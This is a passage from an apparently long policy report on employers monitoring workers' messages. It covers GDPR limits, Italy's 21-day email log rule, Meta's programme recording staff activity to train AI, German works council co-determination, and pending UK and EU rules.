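The best evidence of benefits comes from performance monitoring. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies of electronic performance monitoring, found that call quality was better when assessments were closer together. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, collected data twice from 223 employees in China. Monitoring was associated with better performance whether employers used it to develop staff or to prevent problems, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their abilities. These results suggest that some kinds of monitoring improve performance, even though the average effect across studies is close to zero.

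Software could also make appraisal more consistent because, as Almog and colleagues point out, an employer can apply the same model to every worker, whereas human graders differ. It is also far cheaper. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. But a consistent system can still be unfair, because a classifier that mistakes a dialect for anger will do so for every worker who uses that dialect.

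There is less evidence on how monitoring affects fraud, harassment and security. The UK government says that monitoring can reduce or identify misconduct, strengthen security and reveal unsafe practices, but it gives no measurements of these potential benefits. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of research on staff who might harm their own organisation, identifies protection against such threats as one of employers' main reasons for monitoring. It recommends that organisations collect only what they need to address risks they can document, and calls for empirical research on how to reduce the volume of logs.

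Vendors' figures do not fill this gap. Aware's published total counts the interactions its software processed, not the harassment or leaks it stopped. Even the number of confirmed cases would not be enough, because a victim or an auditor might have reported some of them anyway. An employer would need to know how many cases it would have missed without the software. Any later fall in flags would also be ambiguous, since harassers may have stopped or moved to WhatsApp.

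### The California report

In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, a report on products that monitor workers. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, it names dozens of products and draws on the experiences of 25 California workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing and software engineering. The report found that monitoring was widespread across industries, especially the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints and facial features. Some systems kept tracking people outside working hours. Some workers had lost their jobs and had no recourse because they could not tell whom to speak to.

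Accounts from 25 people can show that a practice exists and how it affects those people, but not how common it is. Without a comparison group, they also cannot measure its effect on stress or performance. Víctor Sánchez, who directs the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, one of the organisations behind the report, told Lansing that the purpose of these tools is to deskill workers. Workers' accounts alone cannot establish employers' motives.

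The coalition recommends that people make decisions about workers, with a right of appeal, and that workers be able to see and correct their data. It would also prohibit intrusive and harmful uses of monitoring and give all workers the power to enforce their rights. The accounts of dismissal support a right of appeal fairly directly, but the case for banning "intrusive" monitoring depends much more on how one weighs privacy against employers' interests.

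Workers also cannot see where their data goes after the software collects it. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* describes a separate investigation in which researchers from four universities studied this question in nine widely used monitoring products.

### What people stop writing

The most important unmeasured harm is the chilling effect on private chats. None of the studies above compared what colleagues wrote to each other with and without monitoring, so they cannot show whether monitoring stopped people from complaining about pay, asking for advice or warning each other about a manager.

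The closest evidence comes from an experiment on AI use. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered questions about images and could rely on an AI's recommendations. When a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, they relied on it 14% less and their performance fell. The change persisted through all 50 rounds of the task. Employees whose employer logs their prompts might similarly avoid a helpful assistant, though hiding reliance on AI is different from keeping quiet about a grievance.

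Interviews give some idea of how self-censorship might feel. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of UK domestic workers and AI devices in their employers' homes, one worker compared monitoring to a constant social spotlight and said "you're not entirely yourself". Many participants felt that surveillance restricted their decisions at work. But a nanny working in front of a camera is in a very different position from an office worker typing in Teams.

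Monitoring's effect on candour is hard to measure because messages that people decide not to send leave no record. Researchers who read private chats would add to the surveillance they wanted to study. A firm could study the effect without having researchers read the chats by introducing a scanner in randomly chosen divisions first. It could then compare those divisions with the others on the number of private messages sent, the number of formal complaints and the answers to an anonymous survey about whether people had held back. A drop in complaints would still be hard to interpret, because people might have fewer problems or be more afraid to report them.

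Court cases are unlikely to reveal this harm. Bărbulescu could challenge his dismissal because his employer had used his messages against him. An employee who decides not to tell a colleague about a harassing manager is not flagged or penalised, so has little to challenge in court. The impact assessment is a better place to consider the problem, because it covers everyone the employer monitors.

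## Limits on keeping messages and reusing them, including to train AI

In Europe, at least, an employer that lawfully collects a message may not keep it forever or reuse it for whatever purpose it later chooses. American federal law has no general equivalent, so an employer that has notified its staff can usually reuse their messages, even to train an AI model. In 2026 Meta began recording its American employees' computer activity to train AI, and stopped after a petition and a security failure.

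### Why old archives became riskier

Three GDPR principles restrict how an employer may collect, use and keep workers' messages. Purpose limitation forbids uses incompatible with the purpose stated at collection. Data minimisation limits collection to what that purpose requires. Storage limitation lets the employer keep messages in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires.

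These principles used to matter less because old messages were hard to use. Reading years of them would take too long, and a keyword search finds only the words someone thought to look for. A language model can search a whole archive for people who seem to be job-hunting or who sound sympathetic to a union, even though nobody had such searches in mind when the firm set up its backups. Workers now depend much more on the law to protect them from these searches.

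Employers can weaken purpose limitation by stating their purposes broadly. The Article 29 Working Party warned in 2013 that phrases such as "future research" are usually too vague. A legal duty to keep messages, such as traders' chats, does not allow employers to use them for other purposes.

### Italy's 21 days

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has given employers a specific number of days for keeping email logs. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 6 giugno 2024* (2024) covers the records that mail servers create automatically, including the sender's and recipient's addresses, the time, the size of any attachments and sometimes the subject line, but not the text of messages. The Garante reasons that the people a worker writes to, and how often, can reveal private matters or opinions. For example, a log might show that an employee writes to a union official every evening or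 to a cancer clinic every month.

Since 1970, Italian law has restricted tools that let employers monitor workers remotely. An employer may use them only for certain purposes, such as safety or protecting company property, and needs a union agreement or official authorisation. The law exempts tools that workers need for their jobs. Employers had assumed that this covered email, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, interprets the exemption narrowly. It accepts that employers may keep email logs for a few days to run the email system, and suggests a maximum of 21 days. Keeping them longer can amount to indirect monitoring, because the logs record everyone's contacts, so the employer must either show that its systems require it or get the agreement or authorisation.

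The guidance creates no new duties, but the Garante soon enforced the law behind it. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025) describes how the regional government of Lombardy kept email logs for 90 days and web browsing logs for 12 months, including failed attempts to open blocked sites. The region said Microsoft had set the 90-day period and the region's administrators could not shorten it. It also said it had never used the logs to check an employee's behaviour.

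Lombardy argued that its browsing logs were anonymous because one supplier knew which network address had visited a site, a second knew which computer had that address, and a third knew whose computer it was. But Lombardy could have this information combined, and ADVANT Nctm's *Il Garante interviene sull'estensione del periodo di conservazione oltre i 21 giorni* reports that the Garante therefore considered the region able to profile and monitor individuals.

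Of the €50,000 fine, €20,000 was for the email logs, €25,000 for keeping browsing logs too long and €5,000 for keeping help desk records too long, according to DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025). The Garante also ordered the region to anonymise browsing logs after 90 days. So an employer can break the law by keeping data too long, even if it never uses the data against anyone.

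The Garante's 21-day limit does not prevent an employer from keeping logs for longer if it can justify doing so to the unions. Security teams may have good reason to, because intruders sometimes stay in a network for months before anyone notices, and investigators then need old logs to trace what they did. Lombardy defended its browsing logs as part of its plan for responding to security incidents, and it signed agreements with the unions during the investigation.

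### Screenshots from colleagues

Employers can also obtain private messages without monitoring software. In May 2025 the Garante fined the motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia €420,000 for using an employee's Facebook posts and private Messenger and WhatsApp messages in disciplinary proceedings. People who could see the posts or had taken part in the chats had sent the company screenshots. The Garante held that the company should not have used the material once it realised it was private.

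The employee had written the messages for friends, and the company used them for an unrelated purpose. An employer therefore needs more justification for using private messages than the fact that someone else sent them in. The situation is different when a worker reports harassment with copies of messages they received, because the messages show the employer how a colleague treated that worker.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

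In April 2026 Meta told its US-based staff that it was installing software, called the Model Capability Initiative, to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. It wanted the data to train AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, because its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus. A spokesperson said that Meta would use the data only to train models, and not to assess performance, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a Reuters report.

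When employees asked whether they could opt out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He also confirmed that the software could record Gmail and suggested that worried staff avoid checking personal email at work. Meta excluded European employees, which Platformer attributes to Europe's privacy laws and worker protections.

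Meta's software could still capture what Europeans wrote. In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that it covered more than 200 apps and websites. Meta acknowledged in its guidance for staff that the software would capture emails and direct messages sent to American colleagues from anywhere in the world. One employee analysed the software's logs and concluded that it also recorded code changes, web addresses and copied text, and stored them unencrypted. Meta called the employee's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not answer questions about them.

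By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption, but its memo did not give the criteria for approval. heise online's *After protests* reports that some employees had already found ways to disable the software. Meta assured staff that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

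That assurance proved wrong within weeks. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that anyone inside the company could open potentially sensitive data from employees' laptops. Quartz (2026) reports that the data included private conversations, performance-related information and, by one employee's account, tax and medical records. Meta paused the programme in late June after an employee filed a high-priority security report. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "no indication" of improper access by employees.

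Meta had still not restarted the programme in mid-September, when the petition had over 1,800 signatures. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the company described the programme as suspended rather than cancelled and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

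### Training on staff chats under the GDPR

A European firm that wants to train an AI assistant on five years of its employees' chats must first decide whether the chats are personal data. They will usually still be personal data after the names are removed, because a message that mentions someone's job, manager and date of surgery identifies them to any colleague. Meta told staff that it would separate its data from identifying information and so could not find or delete one person's records. The GDPR relaxes workers' rights to access and erase data when an organisation can show that it cannot identify them, but this would be hard to show for recordings of named people's chats.

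The trained model may contain personal data too. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. An assistant that can repeat an employee's old messages would fail this test.

The firm must then deal with purpose limitation. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Paul and Sterling that employers collect chats for work communication and to fulfil employment contracts, and that putting them into an AI model is incompatible with those purposes. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the relationship between the parties, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards apply. Helping a team search its own project discussions is fairly close to the original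 purpose, while training a model to do the jobs of the people who wrote the messages is much further from it, especially if the firm plans layoffs.

The firm could largely avoid the compatibility problem for future chats by announcing training as a purpose before it collects them. A new notice cannot change the purpose for which it collected earlier chats.

Training AI on workers' messages also needs a lawful basis, which would probably have to be legitimate interest because workers can rarely consent freely. Building a useful assistant is a real interest, but it is harder to show that using the messages is necessary, since the firm could pay volunteers to perform sample tasks or train on manuals and finished documents. Meta was willing to make its programme optional, which suggests that volunteers might have been enough there too.

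Sensitive data is probably the biggest obstacle. The GDPR generally forbids processing information about health, religion, sexual orientation or union membership unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban can cover the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

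The firm could try to filter the archive first. If staff send 500,000 messages each working day, five years of chats would contain about 625 million. If one in a thousand mentions someone's health, and a filter catches 95% of those messages, more than 31,000 of them would remain. The firm would also have to tell customers and other outsiders whose messages it used, and do an impact assessment. Workers would need a chance to object before training, because removing one person's messages from a finished model can mean training it again.

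A firm could probably train an AI on messages from a support channel where staff discuss software faults, if it announced this in advance, filtered the messages and let people exclude their own. Training on every private chat in the archive would probably be unlawful.

Meta's case also raises the question of whether European law applies when an American colleague's laptop captures a European's message. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data did not fall within "the primary purpose of the tool". That is a weak defence, because the GDPR also covers data that a company collects as a by-product. Sardeli thought it could matter whether regulators regarded the capture as incidental or as monitoring.

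### Training on staff chats under US federal law

An American firm with the same plan could generally copy delivered chats from its own server without breaking the wiretap statute. Recording messages as they arrive, as Meta's software might, is riskier. But if an American employee has consented by continuing to work after a clear notice, that consent would also cover messages from a colleague in Dublin. If an outside provider stores the chats, the firm also needs a contract and staff notices that authorise their release, as the case of Sergeant Quon's pager suggests.

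After that, no general federal rule requires training to be compatible with the purpose for which people wrote the messages. The firm still has narrower duties, such as the duty under disability law to keep confidential the medical information it obtains through medical inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive practices. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms built on users' photos because the company had misled users about facial recognition. Those users were consumers, so employees have less certain protection when their employer breaks a promise about their data.

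Federal law probably allows an American firm that gives its staff clear notice to train AI on their chat messages after they are delivered. State law may be stricter, as it is in California.

### Vendors and data brokers

Most employers buy their monitoring software, so the vendor often holds a copy of the data collected. The GDPR requires a contract that binds the vendor to the employer's instructions. If the vendor uses the messages for its own purposes, such as improving its models, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own lawful basis. The Garante charged Lombardy, among other things, with having an inadequate contract with the suppliers that handled old help desk records.

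The university researchers who investigated monitoring products in the United States found that some of the most common ones had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. According to ABC News, the recipients included data brokers, which collect and sell information about people. An employer that promises to keep monitoring data confidential could break that promise without knowing it, unless its contract with the vendor forbids such sharing and someone checks what the software sends.

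U.S. federal law protects the text of messages better than the records about them. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that provide communication services to the public from disclosing what their customers write. But it lets them sell other customer records to private buyers, and these can include who wrote to whom and when. In Italy, an employer may need a union's agreement just to keep such records for more than 21 days.

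## When works councils and unions must agree

Most workers cannot safely refuse monitoring on their own, so some countries let their representatives refuse for them. Before a European employer introduces software that reads messages, it may have to inform a works council or union, ask for its opinion or obtain its agreement. Works councils have the most power in Austria and Germany. French works councils can delay a system but not block it. Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an agreement with a works council cannot lower the protection that the GDPR gives each worker.

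Collective agreement avoids some of the problems with individual consent. German law makes works council members very hard to dismiss, so they risk less by refusing than an ordinary employee does. They can bargain over details such as who opens a flagged message, whereas a worker who receives a monitoring notice can usually only accept it or leave. They also represent both people in an internal chat. However, a works council decides by majority, so if it accepted sentiment analysis in exchange for more days working from home, the deal would bind even the workers who care most about privacy, and people outside the firm who write to its staff have no vote.

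### Why "intended to monitor" means "able to monitor"

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court has applied this to any device objectively able to monitor employees, whatever the employer means to do with it. The clause would therefore cover a chat archive bought for backups if managers could search it by name, although a literal reading of "intended" would exclude it. An employer's intentions are hard to prove and can change once the software is running. Workers may also feel watched as soon as they know that a device can record them.

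The court has applied this test very widely, including to a company's Facebook page where visitors could comment on employees' work (2016) and an Excel spreadsheet in which an employer recorded attendance (2018). The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024) applied it to a headset system that let supervisors listen to conversations between employees, although the system recorded nothing.

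The local works council in the headset case still lost. The employer had introduced the headsets company-wide and managed them from a central IT department, so the general works council was responsible, according to SHRM's *Germany headset system monitoring subject to co-determination*. The court had reached the same conclusion about Microsoft 365 in 2022. A firm that wants to switch on Purview at all its German sites will therefore normally negotiate once, with the general works council.

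Betriebs-Berater (2024), a German business law journal, also notes that under the headset ruling, the works council usually has no right to co-determination if a device collects data that nobody can link to individual employees. A report on the average sentiment of a large division might therefore not trigger co-determination, but Aware's labels on individual chats would.

### What happens in a deadlock

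If the employer and the works council cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an impartial chair, often a labour judge. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first produces no majority. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, and the employer pays for the proceedings. Until the dispute is settled, the employer may not use the software, and the works council can ask a court to block its use.

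A German works council cannot permanently block monitoring, but it can make the employer justify it to a conciliation committee with a neutral chair. Suppose a firm wants to scan all chats for threats and negative sentiment, and the works council rejects both. The committee might allow a six-month trial of threat detection, let only two named people open flagged messages, and prohibit scanning for sentiment.

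The committee and the two sides must also respect workers' constitutional rights. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered a works agreement on "workload statistics", under which software recorded, stored and analysed the individual steps of employees' work throughout the working day. The court held that this was a serious intrusion that the employer's interests did not justify. A works agreement that gave each employee a running score based on all their messages would face the same objection.

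The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *Mitbestimmung* (2021) that a works council can make an employer end a violation of its co-determination rights but cannot make the employer reverse the consequences. If a firm ran a scanner for six months without the works council's agreement, the council could have it switched off, but individual workers would probably have to challenge any warnings that resulted from it. In 2023 the court also held that an employer and a works council cannot agree to stop judges from considering evidence. Even if a works agreement barred the use of flagged messages to support a dismissal, a judge might still admit them.

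### Expert help and the ChatGPT ruling

A works council needs to understand a system before it can negotiate about it. Krzywdzinski's German case study, *Between control and participation* (2024), examines what each side knows about an algorithmic management system and how that knowledge affects its power. For a chat scanner, the employer has the vendor's documents and test results, while the works council may have only a sales presentation.

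Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council must assess the introduction or use of AI. For other subjects, the works council must show that it needs one. The employer pays, but the two sides must still agree on the choice of expert, the work and the cost. When estimating the cost of the rule, the government assumed that each expert would work for one day. One day might be enough to explain how a classifier works, but hardly enough to test whether it mistakes a dialect or a team's running jokes for anger.

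Some uses of AI at work do not require the works council's agreement. A global medical technology manufacturer let its staff use ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction to ban staff from using ChatGPT and make the employer remove the guidelines.

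The court refused in January 2024. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* describes the ruling as one of the first judicial decisions in this area. According to Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser. OpenAI might have recorded what they typed, but the employer could not see those records. The works council also has a say over rules on employees' conduct, but the court classed the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which the employer can give alone.

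Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses that this employer provided no AI infrastructure. If it had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, its administrators could have imported employees' conversations through OpenAI's compliance feed. That would almost certainly make the system able to monitor staff, even if nobody used the feed. The ruling could therefore encourage employers to leave staff on private accounts. Workers would then have more privacy from their employer, but confidential company data might end up in accounts the firm does not control.

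### How much power representatives have elsewhere

| Country | What the employer needs | If the two sides cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | The works council's consent to monitoring that affects human dignity | The employer may not introduce it |
| Germany | The works council's agreement to any device able to monitor staff | A conciliation committee decides |
| Netherlands | The works council's consent to systems aimed at or suitable for monitoring | The employer can ask a court for permission |
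| Italy | A union agreement on tools that allow remote monitoring | The labour inspectorate can authorise them |
| France | The works council's opinion before the employer decides | The employer may proceed after the consultation |
| United States | Bargaining, if the workers have a union | The employer may proceed after a genuine impasse |

Austrian works councils can veto monitoring that affects human dignity, and no committee or court can overrule them. Less intrusive systems that process staff data also need the council's consent, but a conciliation board can override a refusal. Monitoring that actually violates human dignity is unlawful even if the works council agrees to it. Which category a system falls into is not always clear, but a system that analyses the text of private chats very probably affects dignity.

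The Dutch statute explicitly covers systems that are merely "suitable" for monitoring, a rule German judges had to reach through interpretation. A Dutch court can overrule a works council's refusal if it is unreasonable or if the employer has weighty business reasons. If the employer goes ahead without asking, the works council has a month to declare the decision void.

Under Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute, the source of the dispute over email logs, a union can delay monitoring but cannot stop it if the labour inspectorate approves. Workers cannot waive this protection. In 2017 Italy's highest court held that an employer who had installed cameras without a union agreement could not rely on the workers' consent, reasoning that individual workers are in too weak a position to replace the union.

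In French firms with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the works council, called the social and economic committee, before deciding to introduce monitoring or new technology. The committee usually has one month to give its opinion, or two if it hires an expert. The employer may ignore a negative opinion, but it may not start the rollout until the consultation ends. In February 2025 a judge in Nanterre suspended a company's rollout of several AI tools until it had finished consulting. The company argued that it was only running a pilot, but the judge found that employees were already using the tools, at least in part, so the rollout had begun. The ruling matters for monitoring software because a firm that tests a scanner on real chats is already processing its employees' messages.

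American employers must bargain only where workers have a union, and about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. In Colgate-Palmolive (1997), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer had to bargain over hidden workplace cameras, and the reasoning would extend to software that scans messages for misconduct. But an employer can go ahead once good-faith bargaining reaches an impasse, and the union may have given up its right to bargain in an earlier contract. As in Germany, the remedy may not undo the consequences of the monitoring. Anheuser-Busch installed cameras at a brewery without bargaining and used them to catch workers breaking rules, and in 2007 the Board refused to reinstate those workers.

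Employers seem to monitor conversations far less often in Europe than in the United States. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, the body that represents unions at the OECD, gives the share of firms that monitor workers' conversations as 55% in the United States and 6% in Europe. The figures do not separate written chats from other conversations. Stronger representation may explain part of the gap, but so may the GDPR and European case law on workplace privacy.

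### What a works agreement cannot lower

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in C-65/23 on 19 December 2024 that a works agreement cannot justify processing that the GDPR would not otherwise allow. Some German employers had thought it could, based on Article 88 of the GDPR, which allows collective agreements on employees' data.

In 2017 a German company was testing Workday, a cloud system for personnel data, and sent employee data to its American parent's servers. A works agreement allowed it to transfer details such as names, starting dates and work phone numbers, but it also sent other data, including salaries and private addresses. An employee who chaired the works council sued for €3,000 in damages.

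The Court of Justice held that a works agreement must comply with the GDPR as a whole, not just Article 88. That includes the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation, the need for a lawful basis and the special rules on sensitive data. It also held that national courts must fully review whether the processing is necessary. They do not have to defer to the employer and the works council, even though those parties may know the workplace better.

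A works council's agreement therefore cannot make an unnecessary scanner lawful. If the council let the firm label every private chat by sentiment, a worker could still challenge the labelling in court. However, any safeguards in the agreement count in the employer's favour when a court tests proportionality.

The ruling partly addresses the worry that a majority will trade away a minority's privacy, since each worker keeps the minimum protection the GDPR guarantees. But enforcing that minimum may not be worth the effort for a worker. When the case returned to Germany in May 2025, the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200.

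Employers have some reason to complain about this arrangement. A German firm may spend a year negotiating, make concessions and sign an agreement, then learn from a court that the system was unlawful all along. But letting the agreement settle whether the system is lawful seems worse, because employers would have a strong incentive to find a compliant works council, and workers who had voted against it would have no recourse.

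### An experiment on consultation

The most direct test of whether consultation improves such systems comes from an OECD working paper, *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*. In a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms, researchers simulated an algorithmic management system on a computer and varied its design in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Participants used the simulation to explore different design features, then tried to agree on a set of them in a group discussion, according to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2025), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts.

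Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. The experiment shows that people with different interests can find such a compromise when they can see the effects of each option. It does not show that the design would work, because the firms did not run it and measure the results. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, claim more than this when they write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality".

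Three firms in one country and one industry are also a small sample, and the OECD paper calls for research with more participants, sectors and countries. Managers in Germany know that a works council can take them to a conciliation committee, and managers who are free to ignore the other side might make fewer concessions. The experiment also simulated a system for managing work, and software that reads private chats may leave less room for compromise, since some workers will object to any version of it.

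Surveys suggest that ordinary consultation is often much more limited than it was in the experiment. TUAC reports that 63% of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers, but that these firms mainly consulted managers. It also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

### Bargaining, delay and cost

Aloisi and De Stefano, both labour lawyers, argue that consultation is not enough. Workers who hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it have no real influence, because the employer has already chosen the vendor and signed the contract. They want collective bargaining to cover whether to introduce a system and how to design it. They also argue that data protection law was not designed for this purpose, since a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets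 or excessive pressure. De Stefano and Taes (2023), in *Algorithmic management and collective bargaining*, had already called bargaining the most suitable way to regulate these technologies.

The argument about timing is persuasive for chat scanners because the important choices, such as which channels to cover and whether to score individuals, are made early and are hard to reverse. A union that first sees the software a week before launch can ask for a clearer notice, but it will struggle to get private chats removed from the policy.

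Employers object mainly to the delay and the cost. Stephanie Lees, a data protection lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, says works council consultations can take a long time because employers face "extensive questions" about data protection, AI governance and workers' rights. An employer with offices in six countries may have to answer them separately in each. Cloud software makes this harder because a vendor may add a new classifier every few months, and each one may need new negotiations.

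Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry's association, proposes limiting co-determination to cases where an employer actually uses data to monitor behaviour or performance. That would sensibly exempt the attendance spreadsheet, and perhaps most of the ordinary software that now needs a works council's approval only because it keeps logs. But it would also exempt an archive of labelled chats until a manager first searched it for a reason to dismiss someone. By then the archive could cover years of conversations, and the works council might never learn about the search.

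A better way to reduce the delay is to negotiate about categories of software in advance. At one German telecommunications company, management agreed to consult the works council before buying new technology and to outline its digital plans for the next two years. Such an agreement could approve ordinary tools automatically and require new talks only when the employer wants to analyse the text of messages, rank individuals or look for something new. Negotiation would still take time, but a firm that scans private chats without negotiating risks a court order, as the Nanterre company found.

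These rights depend on workers having representatives. German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but most workplaces have none, and works councils cover only about 40% of private-sector employees. The Netherlands requires works councils only in firms with at least 50 people. Austrian employers without a works council need each worker's individual consent to monitoring that affects human dignity, which brings back the problem collective agreement was meant to solve. For workers without representatives, the GDPR's individual rights are the main protection in Europe, and most American workers lack even those.

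### Three options for Britain

British employers have no general duty to obtain a works council's agreement. Under 2004 regulations, employees of firms with at least 50 staff can request arrangements for information and consultation, but normally at least 2% of them must ask. Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, discuss labour lawyers' calls for workers to have a say in how employers use algorithmic management, including the idea that unions should make "negotiating the algorithm" a central aim.

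The UK's governing Labour Party had promised something close to this. Its Plan to Make Work Pay says that employers should consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives, with a view to agreement, before introducing surveillance technology. The government repeated that commitment in its July 2026 consultation but offered three options, one of which would create no legal duty.

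The strongest option is a legal duty to consult unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring. The others are a statutory code of practice with guidance, and guidance without legal force. Pinsent Masons reports that the government named no preferred option and had not decided whether to intervene. The government acknowledged that it would be hard to define which technologies a legal duty should cover. Its own definition covers any digital tool that collects information about workers, so it could raise the same problem as Germany's attendance spreadsheet.

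Even the first option would give British workers much less power than German workers have, since an employer that has consulted properly can still go ahead. But it would make employers explain a system while they could still change it, and it would cover workers without a union if they elected representatives. A statutory code might achieve part of this if tribunals took it into account in dismissal cases. Guidance alone would add little, because the ICO already advises employers to consult workers.

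### The European Parliament's request and the Quality Jobs Act

The European Parliament called for employers and workers to set rules on data collectively in its December 2025 resolution, which also rejected consent as a ground for automated monitoring. It cited a survey in which fewer than half of people in work said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers said they had done so. Only 18% of workers reported a detailed explanation that covered drawbacks and their rights. In the same survey, 77% of Europeans supported involving workers in designing and adapting workplace technology.

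Parliament wants a directive that would guarantee information and consultation, along with transparency and human oversight. A 2002 EU directive already requires larger firms to consult on decisions likely to change work organisation substantially, but employers can argue that a scanner running in the background doesn't change how people work. Pape notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, that the EU's AI Act requires employers only to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. The deadline for member states to adopt the Platform Work Directive was 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), but the directive's rules on algorithmic management protect only people who work through digital platforms.

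The European Commission may respond through the Quality Jobs Act, a planned package of employment law. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) lists five areas the package could cover: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The Commission consulted employers' organisations and unions until 28 September 2026 and had not decided whether to propose one directive or several laws.

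Unions want binding rules. IndustriAll Europe reported that, after Parliament's vote, the European Trade Union Confederation called for legislation on AI at work within the Act. Employers are much more cautious. BusinessEurope (2023), their main EU association, argued that algorithmic management can reduce workloads and increase job satisfaction, and Pape reports that it now warns against harming competitiveness through excessive regulation. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, and to make employers suspend harmful systems. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy from vendors.

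Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for the Act, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The Commission does not appear to have done so by 5 December 2026. Its web page *Future of Work in Europe* still describes a consultation on telework, due to feed into the Act, as under way. Once the Commission adopts the proposal, Parliament and the member states will have to agree on a text, and governments usually get about two years to write a directive into national law. Workers are therefore unlikely to gain new rights from the Act before 2029.

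## Inferences and conversations that are off limits

Most legal limits still allow monitoring if the employer has a strong enough reason. A few rules are bans with listed exceptions, and normally neither a worker's consent nor a works council's agreement can lift them. Some prohibit inferences, such as how a worker feels or whether they might join a union, and others protect conversations, such as reports to a whistleblowing channel. These bans are easier to apply than a proportionality test, but what they cover depends heavily on how they define their terms. For example, the EU and California both ban emotion recognition at work, but only California's ban clearly covers the text of a chat.

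### The EU ban and biometric data

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain it, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). The Act's preamble explains that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, that the software is unreliable, and that workers have less power than their employers.

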